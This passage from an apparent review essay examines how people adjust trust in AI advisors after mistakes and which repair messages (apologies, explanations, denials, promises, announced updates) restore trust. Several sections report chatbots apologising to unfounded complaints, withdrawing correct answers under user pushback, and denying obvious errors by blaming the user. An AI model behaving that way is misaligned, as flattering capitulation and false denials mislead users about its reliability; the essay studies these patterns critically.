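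Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which people used a model's performance in mathematics to judge how well it would do in physics, but not in literature. In terms of the formula, they used a high q for physics and a low q for literature. This is sensible when judging people, but we shouldn't assume without evidence that it is right when judging an AI.

### All the work or none of it

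If you believe that an AI uses one general ability for everything it does, you will tend to give it either all of your work or none. Dreyfuss and Raux prove a version of this for a user who assumes that tasks are exactly as hard for an AI as they are for people, and who knows how able people are. Such a user can't settle on giving the AI only one of two tasks. If the user sees the AI beat people at one task, they conclude that it has more ability than people and must beat them at the other task too, and they conclude the opposite if they see it lose.

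They tested this with easy and hard mathematics questions. People got 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each right, so the best plan was to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants practised on 60 questions, each time choosing between a random person and the AI and learning whether the one they chose had answered correctly. They then decided who would answer ten questions of each kind.

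For 59 participants, the AI was named Morgan and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 saw an anonymous "black box". Of those who saw Morgan, 34% gave everything to the AI and 55% divided the work correctly, compared with 15% and 73% of those who saw the black box. A human-like presentation therefore seems to encourage people to judge an AI as they would a person. In an earlier, larger sample, the black box also made people less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to divide the work correctly. Dreyfuss and Raux think this was because many of those participants misjudged which questions people found hard.

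Most participants in both groups divided the work correctly, which they would not have done if they had fully projected human difficulty onto the AI. Giving the AI the ten easy questions was a mistake, but in this case it lost only about one right answer. The same mistake would lose more right answers with an AI that is excellent at hard work and poor at something simple.

### Odd mistakes and plausible ones

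Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org. Dewey picks the best match from a set of answers that people have checked, rather than writing its own, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to the wrong question. Someone who asked which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person might misunderstand the question in the first way.

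The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. Half the parents saw reasonable misunderstandings and half saw odd ones. The odd ones lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust in Dewey by 75% more.

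Afterwards, parents could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen odd mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. The difference in use is uncertain because those percentages represent only about six and 15 people.

According to the podcast Colloquy, 95% of Dewey's answers were helpful, so parents who gave up on it were probably missing useful answers. But the experiment does not show that odd mistakes are uninformative. Showing that would require comparing several chatbots to see whether those that make odd mistakes are wrong more often. Dewey matches texts in its own way, so an answer that seems bizarre to a parent may be a close match by the program's method, but parents could not have known this.

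Plausible mistakes may also do more harm, because they are harder to notice. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will notice at once and ask again.

### When people see the whole pattern

A later experiment found no clear evidence that mistakes on easy tasks did more harm than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger diagrams with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. If a randomly drawn price was no higher than their bid, they bought the chance at that price, which gave them a reason to bid what it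 was worth to them.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). In a questionnaire, however, errors on easy diagrams reduced participants' belief that AI makes them more productive significantly more than errors on hard ones did (p = 0.036). An exploratory analysis suggested that errors on easy diagrams may also have lowered bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI.

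The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Participants in the mathematics experiment saw a single answer, while Anthis's participants saw ten. Anthis's participants who saw the tool fail on the easy diagrams also saw it succeed on all the hard ones, which partly makes up for the failure. This is true even if people judge the AI exactly as they would a student. With the numbers above, a student who misses an easy question and gets a hard one right has a 62.5% chance of being the weak one, and so does a student who does the reverse. (I chose these numbers to fit the Rasch model, a standard way of scoring tests, in which only the total number of right answers matters if everyone gets the same questions.) Anthis's result is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped projecting human difficulty onto AI, and better evidence that a silly mistake does less harm when people also see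 what the AI does well.

Anthis and colleagues propose a different explanation, that people care both how well an AI's pattern of errors fits their expectations and how clearly they can see the pattern. Calculators are nothing like people, but everyone relies on them because their abilities are well known. In the experiment, participants could probably spot failures on easy diagrams as readily as failures on hard ones, especially since they also saw a summary of the results.

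The bids also changed less than the tool's success rate. Someone who only wanted to maximise expected earnings would bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so bids of 27 and 21 cents correspond to chances of 54% and 42%. The tool had succeeded on 90% and 50% of the diagrams. Some of the caution after one error is understandable, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their skill, and many people dislike gambling. But the chance implied by their bids fell by only 12 points when the success rate fell by 40, which fits the slow revision that Biswas and colleagues found.

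### Carrying an opinion from one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues measured something close to q directly, because their participants used the same simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Participants whose belief in the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief about three points higher. In a simpler statistical model, the figure was just over four points.

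Part of this link could come from differences between people rather than from experience, since someone who is generally optimistic about AI will give high ratings on every task. The statistical model partly accounts for such differences. The AI's actual accuracy is better evidence, because the order of the tasks was random. Participants who had just worked with a more accurate AI started the next task with more favorable beliefs about the AI. This effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs at the end of the earlier task, so the AI's accuracy seems to have mattered only through its effect on those beliefs.

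Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. Participants didn't know that the researchers had scripted the AI's accuracy on each task. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that one hidden fault affects both grammar and travel planning should carry over about 30% of the change in trust, which is roughly what participants did. Whether 30% is right for real chatbots depends on the tasks.

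The effect on later beliefs is lasting but modest. If one user finishes the grammar task believing that the AI is right 40% of the time and another believing 70%, they will start the next task about nine points apart. With a prior strength of 10, seeing the same ten answers reduces the gap to four and a half points under the counting rule, and to six for people who learn at half speed. Carry-over does more damage when it stops people from trying the second task, as in the hot stove effect.

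### One AI's failure and the reputation of the rest

People also hold one AI's mistakes against other AIs. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services. In a typical one, participants read a news article about a woman with cerebral palsy whose hours of home care fell from 56 a week to 32 after a recalculation by the state of Arkansas. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The table gives the average ratings from four of the experiments:

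| Failure in the article | Participants | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Checks for benefit fraud | 202 people with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

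In each case, people expected algorithms to repeat the failure more than other people would, by about half a point or slightly more. Longoni and colleagues argue that this is because people think algorithms are all alike. In the experiment on unemployment benefits, participants rated how similar algorithms doing such work are to each other at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expectations. Knowing more about AI, measured by a 16-question test, made no difference.

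In these four experiments, anyone who rated algorithms had first read about a failure, so participants may have expected more errors from algorithms all along. A further experiment makes this less likely. The gap disappeared when participants read that the failing algorithm or person belonged to a group whose members had little in common, and that information should not have removed a general dislike of algorithms.

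*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found, in four experiments, that people generalise an AI's errors more widely than a person's. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from mistakes. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since evidence that one AI has learned from its mistake would do little to reassure someone who thinks all the others still share the fault.

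Other work, summarised by Biswas and colleagues, found similar effects for poor performance and for bad conduct. Richardson and colleagues had people work with several algorithms on forecasting and sorting tasks, and bad results from one made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Manoli and colleagues found that harmful behaviour by one AI made people more distrustful of all AIs, and that the same behaviour by one person had a smaller effect on distrust of all people. An AI's misconduct can do this greater damage to the reputation of others of its kind even when people judge the act itself less harshly. Studies reviewed by Longoni and colleagues found that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does.

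### When is one AI's mistake evidence about another?

Longoni and colleagues think that people generalise too much, because government agencies either build their own systems or buy them from various contractors, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. But software, unlike people, can be copied exactly. If Kentucky had bought the same program as Arkansas, its program would have had the same errors. Copying is common with chatbots, since many products run on models from the same few companies. If two legal research tools use the same model, a mistake the model makes in one is strong evidence about the other. The evidence is weaker if the mistake came from something only one tool has, such as its database.

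Many models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer, and the same model can perform very differently depending on this setting. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Kelly and colleagues found that the chance of getting a whole group right on mathematics and rule-following was 97.5% at high effort and 55.1% at low effort. On vision, it was 69.9% at high effort and 66.8% at low effort. A user who catches a calculation error at low effort has therefore learned little about the model at high effort, but if the model misreads a picture, more effort will probably not help.

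A model's mistake is weaker evidence about other models with the same brand name than about that model itself. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a 26% chance of getting a whole group right, while GPT-6 Astra, from the same generation, had an 83% chance. Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 50% in version 5.1 to 74% in version 5.2. Someone who judges a company's best model by its cheapest model's mistake could be badly wrong.

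These differences also mean that a silly mistake can be informative when a user doesn't know which model is answering. On single tries, the weakest of the 18 models got 31% of these easy questions wrong and the best got 2%. If an app could be running either of them, one such mistake multiplies the odds that it's the weak one by about 14. This gives people some reason to think less of an AI that fails at something easy.

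Models from different companies share some faults too, probably because the companies use similar training methods and much of the same text. Kelly and colleagues found that within a group of near-identical questions, different models tended to fail on the same one. In an extreme case, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same question about spatial relations. Overall, the models got that question wrong 72% of the time, but got its three near-copies wrong only 3% of the time. For a question like this, rewording it would help the user more than asking another company's model in the same words.

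Such cases may be unusual, since Kelly and colleagues had looked for questions that models get wrong. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 questions about images that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Eleven strong models all got 261 of them right, and only two questions were missed by nine or more of the models. So when one model missed a question, another strong model could nearly always answer it. But the blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* describes a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This is a second-hand account, but if it is right, agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems.

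For the lawyer, the likely cause of the mistake matters more than the subject. If a chatbot invented a citation because it was working from memory, the lawyer should also doubt its unsourced quotations and statistics, whether they concern law or medicine, and the citations of any other chatbot that works from memory. The same doubt applies to a deadline the chatbot recalled from memory, but not to one that a separate calendar program calculated. Kelly and colleagues describe another fault that could easily occur across subjects. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or had accepted a false premise. A lawyer who sees a chatbot apply the usual rule to an unusual case should watch for this fault whenever a question differs from the standard one.

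### Trusting the AI outside one's own field

The opposite error is to carry over too little distrust. A tax adviser may catch a chatbot making mistakes about tax and then believe what it says about a medicine. The novelist Michael Crichton described the same habit in newspaper readers, who find an article on their own subject full of errors, then turn the page and believe the next article. He called it the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

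Suppose the tax adviser starts out thinking that the chatbot is right 95% of the time on both tax and medicine, with a prior strength of 10. The adviser then checks 20 answers about tax and finds four wrong, which lowers the estimate for tax to 85%. If there is an even chance that the same fault affects medicine, the estimate for medicine should fall to 90%, which doubles the expected share of wrong answers from 5% to 10%.

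Some difference between the two estimates is reasonable. Experts probably ask harder questions in their own field than outsiders do, so a chatbot may well do better on the adviser's simple question about a medicine than on a difficult one about tax. But the adviser will notice fewer of its mistakes about medicine. If unnoticed mistakes count as right answers, the estimate for medicine will gradually rise again with every question, even if the adviser lowered it at first.

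The carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found suggests that people do not entirely forget what they saw in another task. However, their participants learned the correct answer after every question, so the experiment left out the unnoticed mistakes that make this error likely. The experiment also found that people rely on an AI more where they feel less able. Among participants with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, those whose self-confidence was 20 points lower were more likely to hand a question to the AI, with a chance of 58% rather than 50%, for example. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot could more easily talk students out of a correct answer when they were less sure of it.

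Both findings fit the tax adviser's behaviour, but neither tests it directly. A direct test would compare experts who had seen a chatbot make mistakes in their own field with experts who had seen no mistakes. Both groups would then use the chatbot in another field without being told which answers were right. If they relied on it equally there, seeing the mistakes would have had no effect where the experts were least able to catch new ones.

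## Do apologies, explanations and promises restore trust?

In most of the experiments described so far, participants saw a mistake and went straight on to the next question. But real chatbots usually respond when a user points out an error. If the lawyer writes that the cited case does not exist, the chatbot will probably apologize, and perhaps explain the error or promise that the next citation will be correct. Researchers call anything an advisor says or does to restore trust after a mistake "trust repair".

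### What an AI can say after a mistake

Most experiments test some of four replies: apologies, explanations, denials and promises. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having the Right Attitude*, define an apology as an expression of regret, an explanation as clear reasoning about why the mistake happened, a denial as a rejection of blame, and a promise as a statement of intent to do better. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, added the announced update, which tells the user that the model behind the answers has changed. From the lawyer's chatbot, the five might sound like this:

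| Reply | Example | How it is supposed to work |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry, I got that citation wrong." | It shows regret, so the user forgives the mistake |
| Explanation | "I wrote that citation from memory and did not look it up." | It tells the user what caused the mistake |
| Denial | "The citation is correct. Your database must be incomplete." | It moves the blame, so the user has no reason to think less of the advisor |
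| Promise | "I will look up every citation from now on." | It turns the user's attention to future answers |
| Announced update | "You are now using an improved model." | It gives the user a reason to think the fault has gone |

The last column is mostly theory. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that researchers have not yet established how each reply affects the beliefs that make up trust, such as the belief that a robot is competent or means well.

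An apology or explanation that gives a reason for the mistake also assigns blame, either to the advisor itself (internal attribution) or to something outside it, such as poor input (external attribution).

These ideas come from research on trust between people. In 2006, Kim and colleagues found that people who had failed through incompetence regained more trust by taking the blame than by blaming something else, according to *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025). Taking the blame suggested that they were honest and more likely to correct the behaviour. Both are harder to infer from a sentence that a program produces.

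### Do these replies work better than silence?

An AI advisor that goes back to giving good answers will regain some trust even without an apology, explanation or promise. To find out whether such a message helps, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same mistakes and later answers without the message.

Esterwood and Robert combined 22 robot studies that had such a group, with 3,763 participants in total. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that the messages had a statistically significant effect, but that Esterwood called it too small to be practically meaningful. Apologies and explanations worked best.

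The studies behind that average have conflicting results. Esterwood and Robert (2022) listed seven experiments on robots' apologies. The apologies repaired trust in three, failed to repair it in three and damaged it in one. Explanations had one success, three failures and one mixed result. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) says there is little theory to predict which reply will work when. But if the true effect is small and most experiments are too small to measure it reliably, we would expect scattered results, and they may need no deeper explanation.

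Recent experiments with chatbots have been more favourable. In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), 357 people used the customer service chatbot of a simulated online shop, which either misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. They trusted the chatbot more if it then apologised, explained the error or offered alternatives than if it attempted no repair. Asking the customer questions did not help, and repairs the chatbot made by itself generally worked better than those that needed the customer's help. Tabatabaei and colleagues mention a similar finding that people trusted robots more when the robots tried to fix a problem, even imperfectly, than when the robots did nothing.

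The same seems to hold when the work is physical. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant based on a language model. Participants trusted the assistant significantly more if it told them about its mistakes than if it did not try to repair trust.

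### Apologies, denials, promises and updates compared

Pareek and colleagues tested four of the replies on an AI advisor. Half of their 300 participants looked at shapes and half at animals, and a simulated AI said what each picture showed. Some pictures were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat. Others were invented shapes or obscure animals, such as the markhor, that participants could not identify on their own. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right, without learning the correct answers.

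The AI was right about 80% of the time on the first ten pictures, 20% on the next ten and 80% on the last ten. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals after the bad spell. Before the last ten pictures, four groups read a message from the AI and a fifth read nothing. The table shows how far trust at the end differed from that of the group without a message, in points on the same scale and adjusted for earlier trust:

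| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Announced update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the announced update restored clearly more trust than silence, and it raised average trust above its level before the bad spell. The promise made no difference. The apology did clearly better than the denial, but its advantage over silence was small enough to be chance. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

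Participants' later comments help explain the order. Some gave the AI a second chance because it seemed sorry, while others pointed out that a machine has no feelings. Several doubted that the AI could keep a promise to improve, and one had "assumed it was doing its best already". The update message avoided both objections because it did not require people to believe that a machine could feel regret or try harder. Pareek and colleagues add that the message implied a cause for the errors, a faulty earlier model.

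The denial failed at least partly because participants knew it was false. They had watched the AI misname circles and cats, and some thought it was trying to deceive them. A denial might work better when users can't check the answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot talked many students out of correct answers, so a confident chatbot can probably also persuade some users to accept an answer they suspected was wrong.

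Denial has a poor record with robots too. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which denial sometimes did worse than no repair, and in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) it made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. However, Esterwood and Robert list three earlier studies of denials by robots, and one of them found that denial worked.

### Should the AI blame itself or something else?

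An apology that gives no reason may do nothing to restore trust in an AI. *Apologizing artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper in *AI & Society* summarised by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, reports two experiments in which people took advice from either an AI or a human expert. They estimated weights, a task with a right answer, or scored attractiveness, which is a matter of taste. The advisor gave accurate estimates and then one that was badly wrong. It then said nothing, apologised without a reason, or apologised and blamed either itself or something else.

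The apology alone did not restore reliance on the AI or confidence in it. After the mistake and the apology, the weight of advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human expert. For example, a person who had moved 80% of the way towards the AI's estimates would now move only 35%. The drop was larger for estimates of weight, where people expect an AI to do well, than for estimates of attractiveness. But participants' stated confidence in the advice did not fall significantly further for the AI than for the human.

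These results support the idea that people are harsher on machines. Leffrang and colleagues could not confirm this in their flood experiment. But a larger fall does not necessarily leave the AI with less influence than the human, because participants may have given the AI's advice more weight to begin with, as people did in the experiments by Logg and colleagues.

Giving a reason did help in the task that had a right answer. An apology that blamed something outside the AI restored more reliance than one that blamed the AI, and it worked better for the AI than for the human expert. One suggested explanation is that people assume an AI's competence is fixed, so they expect a limitation it admits to persist, whereas bad input may not recur. This fits the common belief that machines can't learn from mistakes.

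Chen and colleagues found the opposite with an AI doctor. They asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting it about fish oil supplements and getting advice that conflicted with what they already knew. Participants then read one of eight versions of the rest of the conversation. In each version, the doctor blamed either itself or the user, used a factual or warm tone, and appeared as a human-like figure or in an ordinary ChatGPT window.

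Average trust was 5.35 out of 7 at the start, 3.19 after the bad advice and 3.88 after the repair, so people regained about a third of what they had lost. Every version contained some kind of repair, which means the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one. Trust was higher when the doctor blamed itself (3.99) than when it blamed the user (3.77), but the advantage came mostly from one combination:

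| How the AI doctor appeared | It blamed itself | It blamed the user |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT window, factual | 4.11 | 3.36 |
| ChatGPT window, warm | 3.82 | 3.61 |
| Human-like, factual | 3.89 | 3.73 |
| Human-like, warm | 4.13 | 4.38 |

Each average comes from about 64 people, so only the gap in the top row is clearly larger than chance would explain. People disliked a plain, businesslike program that blamed them for the error, but the same accusation did little or no harm when a human-like doctor made it with sympathy.

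### Why do the studies disagree about blame?

A likely reason is that researchers define internal and external causes differently. In *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, the external apology said the information fed into the AI had not included similar images, and the internal one said the tool did not yet support certain features. Chen and colleagues treated bad information as an internal cause. Their internal message said the system had retrieved inaccurate information, and their external one said the user had provided too little information.

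In one study, therefore, blaming the information the AI had used worked better than admitting that the tool was limited, and in the other it worked better than blaming the user. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* is compatible with this reading. Its 37 participants thought an AI was more intelligent and likeable when it sincerely accepted the blame than when it blamed others. The reading is still a guess, because neither of the first two studies compared all three kinds of blame.

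The type of task does not explain the disagreement. Blaming something external helped when people estimated weights but not when they scored attractiveness. Choosing a suitable dose of fish oil is much more like estimating a weight than scoring attractiveness, yet Chen and colleagues found no advantage for external blame.

Human likeness is a more popular explanation, but the evidence for it is contradictory. Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, had 193 people make 40 investment choices on an AI's advice. A human-like AI regained more trust when it blamed itself, while a machine-like AI regained more when it blamed something else. This agrees with *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, which recommends external blame for AI that doesn't imitate a person. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, self-blame helped the machine-like doctor and made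 no clear difference to the human-like one. Chen and colleagues also reverse part of Kim and Song's result, reporting that external blame worked better for human-like AI, which makes the two papers look more consistent than they are.

The choice of measure could also matter. Chen and colleagues asked people whether the doctor seemed trustworthy, competent and willing to look after patients' health interests. Accepting the blame might well improve how people rate the doctor's intentions without making them more likely to follow the next piece of advice. When people estimated weights, apologies that blamed an external cause led them to move further towards the AI's advice, but the type of apology had no significant effect on their stated confidence in the AI. No experiment has yet separated the effect of the measure from the effect of the wording.

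In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research and found that self-blame did better in most studies. They suggest that an apology's effect depends on whether it agrees with the user's own view of the cause, though nobody has tested this directly. The study of AI doctors provides weak evidence for this. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the AI had caused the failure by retrieving inaccurate information. Those who had read that the user was to blame still gave an average of 3.54, close to the middle of the scale, so many of them had probably not accepted the accusation. Similarly, the lawyer who has searched the official database and found no such case will not be persuaded by a chatbot that blames the search.

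Blaming external factors also repaired trust in a robot that departed from a person's instructions. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which such a robot blamed its integrity, its ability or external factors, or gave no explanation. Blaming external factors repaired trust best, and blaming its integrity repaired it least. A user has more reason to worry if the robot broke the rules on purpose than if something external interfered.

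### When should the apology come?

Two experiments seem to conflict on when to try to repair trust. Klein and colleagues found that early repair tended to work better than late repair in the LEGO task. But *When Robots Say No* also mentions an experiment in which a robot that had already made a mistake tried to lead people out of a building in a simulated emergency. More people followed it if it tried to repair trust during the emergency than if it had done so after the mistake. According to OwnYourAI's summary, the review by Harland and colleagues also found mixed evidence on timing.

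Both results would make sense if a message works best just before people decide whether to rely on the advisor again. Someone building a LEGO car makes that decision at the next step, so an early message comes just before it. In the emergency, the decision came some time after the mistake, and people may have forgotten an earlier apology or thought it no longer relevant. If this is right, a chatbot's apology for a false citation would most affect whether the lawyer relies on its next answer, and a reminder would have more effect than the original apology if the lawyer came back a week later.

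### What happens after another mistake?

Most of the chatbot experiments stop after one attempt to repair trust, but an advisor that apologises may well be wrong again. The University of Michigan describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded to each with an apology, denial, explanation or promise. After the third mistake, none of these responses had fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy.

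Trust that stays below its starting level has not necessarily collapsed. In *Having the Right Attitude*, a robot in a virtual warehouse fetched ten boxes, and participants checked the serial numbers. It brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth tries. Someone who started out thinking the robot was right 90% of the time, with a prior strength of 10 (the weight of ten earlier tries), should have ended at 80%. Full restoration would therefore have been the wrong goal, because an apology that brought that person back to 90% would have made their estimate less accurate.

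Among the 100 participants in that experiment, people's attitude to working with robots affected how well the repairs worked, especially after the second mistake, and it mattered most for promises. Esterwood and Robert had predicted that promises and explanations would appeal to people who like working with robots, because both let them keep their good opinion. People with a low opinion of robots don't have this reason to believe a promise.

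A promise makes things worse if the mistake recurs. Both Tabatabaei and colleagues and *WSM-Aware HRI* cite experiments on this. In one, after a robot failed a second time, trust fell further if it had promised to improve than if it had not responded to the first failure at all. This reaction is reasonable, because if the chatbot promises to look up every citation and then invents another, the lawyer has learned that it still invents cases and that its assurances about its own conduct are unreliable.

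Apologies and explanations also become less effective as mistakes accumulate, according to research summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI*. Even one more mistake can undo their effect. One participant in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues trusted the AI again after it apologised, then lost that trust when it failed to recognise a cow.

### Do people rely on the AI more, or only say they trust it?

Most of these results are ratings of trust, but the few experiments that also measured behaviour suggest that ratings can miss effects on what people do. TU Dortmund reports a later study by Konopka and Wiesche in which 261 people used conversational AI agents that had a simulated system failure. Human-like repairs and explanations restored stated trust about equally well, but significantly more people kept using the AI after an explanation than after a human-like repair.

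In *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, blaming something external changed how far people followed the AI's weight estimates more clearly than it changed their confidence in them. Both studies found an effect on behaviour but little or no effect on trust ratings. The reverse could also happen, with a gracious apology improving the rating of an AI that people have stopped using.

Other studies measure stated intentions and preferences, which are even further from reliance. Chen and colleagues found that people who reported one more point of trust also reported about 0.9 points more intention to keep using the AI doctor. But participants gave both answers in the same questionnaire, about a consultation they had only imagined. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) asked 162 people which apologies they preferred from a chatbot. Most preferred an apology with an explanation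 to a routine or purely sympathetic one, although they sometimes favoured sympathy when the error was a biased answer. These findings are useful for writing apologies that people like, but the lawyer may like an apology and still check the chatbot's next citation before relying on it.

Pareek and colleagues recorded whether participants agreed with the AI about the obscure animals and invented shapes, which is a measure of reliance. The odds of agreement were about 1.6 times as high when the AI had just named a familiar picture correctly as when it had just got one wrong. They could have used these data to test whether the apology, denial, promise or update changed how often people followed the AI, but they report the messages' effects only on stated trust, so this remains unclear.

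The most consistent findings on stated trust are that it usually recovers only partly and that denying an obvious mistake helps little or makes things worse. Apologizing or explaining usually works at least as well as saying nothing. The two studies that measured whether people later relied on the advisor tested different things, so there is too little evidence to rank the replies by their effect on reliance.

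Even fewer studies test whether people were right to rely on the AI again. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, the AI was equally accurate in all five groups, but on the animal task people trusted it about a point more after the update than after the denial. Those two levels of trust can't both have been right. The AI's accuracy also went back up to 80% after every message, so the design favoured any message that raised trust. If accuracy had stayed at 20%, the update would probably have misled people more than the other messages.

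A better test would give the same message to users of two AIs, one with the fault corrected and one without. A good message would help people follow the corrected AI when it was right, without making them follow the uncorrected one when it was wrong. Konopka and Wiesche found that explanations kept more people using the AI, which doesn't show whether the explanations helped, because continued use is good only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it. Klein and colleagues describe telling users about failures as important for calibrating trust, but a message that raises trust improves calibration only if trust was too low before.

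## Does an apology or explanation show that the mistake will not recur?

An apology or explanation after a mistake justifies more trust only if it is more likely to come from an advisor that will now do better than from one that won't. For example, a chatbot that gave a lawyer a wrong citation may write, "I'm sorry, I got that citation wrong." If it is equally likely to write this whether or not it still has the fault, the apology doesn't help the lawyer tell whether the fault is gone.

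Bayes' rule turns this test into a calculation:

new odds that the fault is gone = old odds × (chance of this reply if the fault is gone / chance of this reply if it remains)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the fault is gone, which is odds of 3 to 7. The table shows what an apology should do to that estimate for three invented advisors:

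| Chance of an apology if the fault is gone | Chance of an apology if it remains | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 30% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 22% |

The first advisor apologises after nearly every challenge, so its apologies carry no information about whether the fault is gone. Warmer or more detailed wording would help only if it depended on whether the fault was gone. The third advisor apologises most often when it can't do any better, so its apology is a reason to trust it slightly less.

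A human colleague's apology is often evidence that the mistake will not recur. The colleague admits a failing and will look worse if it happens again after a promise, so someone who doesn't mean to change has a reason to keep quiet. A chatbot doesn't face these consequences, so its apology doesn't provide the same evidence.

### Chatbots apologise whether or not they were wrong

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a conversation in which a user told Microsoft Copilot that an answer from another day had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and offered to "make sure I provide the correct information this time". It had not seen the earlier answer and did not know the topic, so it would presumably have apologised just as readily if the complaint had been made up.

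Magnus and colleagues conclude that chatbots tend to apologise because a user has expressed a grievance, whether or not the grievance has any basis. They illustrate this with selected examples from 2023 and 2024. They also note that different chatbots, or the same one at different times, will respond differently, so we can't infer from these examples how often a current model does this.

An unfounded apology does more harm when the chatbot also takes back a correct answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a user responds to every answer with "I don't think that's right." The chatbot withdraws nine of its ten wrong answers, but also 36 of its 90 right ones. A user who accepted every withdrawal would discard four right answers for every wrong one.

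If the chatbot withdrew only nine of its right answers, half of its withdrawals would be justified. A withdrawal is also stronger evidence of a mistake when the user has a good reason to object. In the earlier example, six of the AI's 20 odd-looking answers were wrong. If a user challenged only those 20, about half of the withdrawn answers would be wrong, even with the chatbot that gives in easily.

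Similarly, a chatbot's standing by an answer is evidence that the answer is right only if the chatbot defends right answers more often than wrong ones. In the first example, the chatbot stands by 55 answers, and only one of them is wrong. If a chatbot defends both equally often, even a persuasive defense doesn't help the user judge whether an answer is right.

Users can estimate these rates. The lawyer could ask 20 questions from closed cases, object to every answer in the same words, and count how many of the right answers and how many of the wrong ones the chatbot withdraws. For a single doubtful answer, asking for the source is better than asking whether the chatbot is sure, because the lawyer can look up a link or a quotation from a judgment but cannot check a reply such as "You're right, I apologise".

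### Can an AI explain its own mistake?

A user can learn more from an explanation than from an apology, because the user may be able to test the explanation. If the chatbot says it wrote a citation from memory, for example, its citations should improve when it searches a database. A good explanation may also be a reason to trust the chatbot less. If the chatbot explains that it has no access to a case database, it will probably make the same mistake again.

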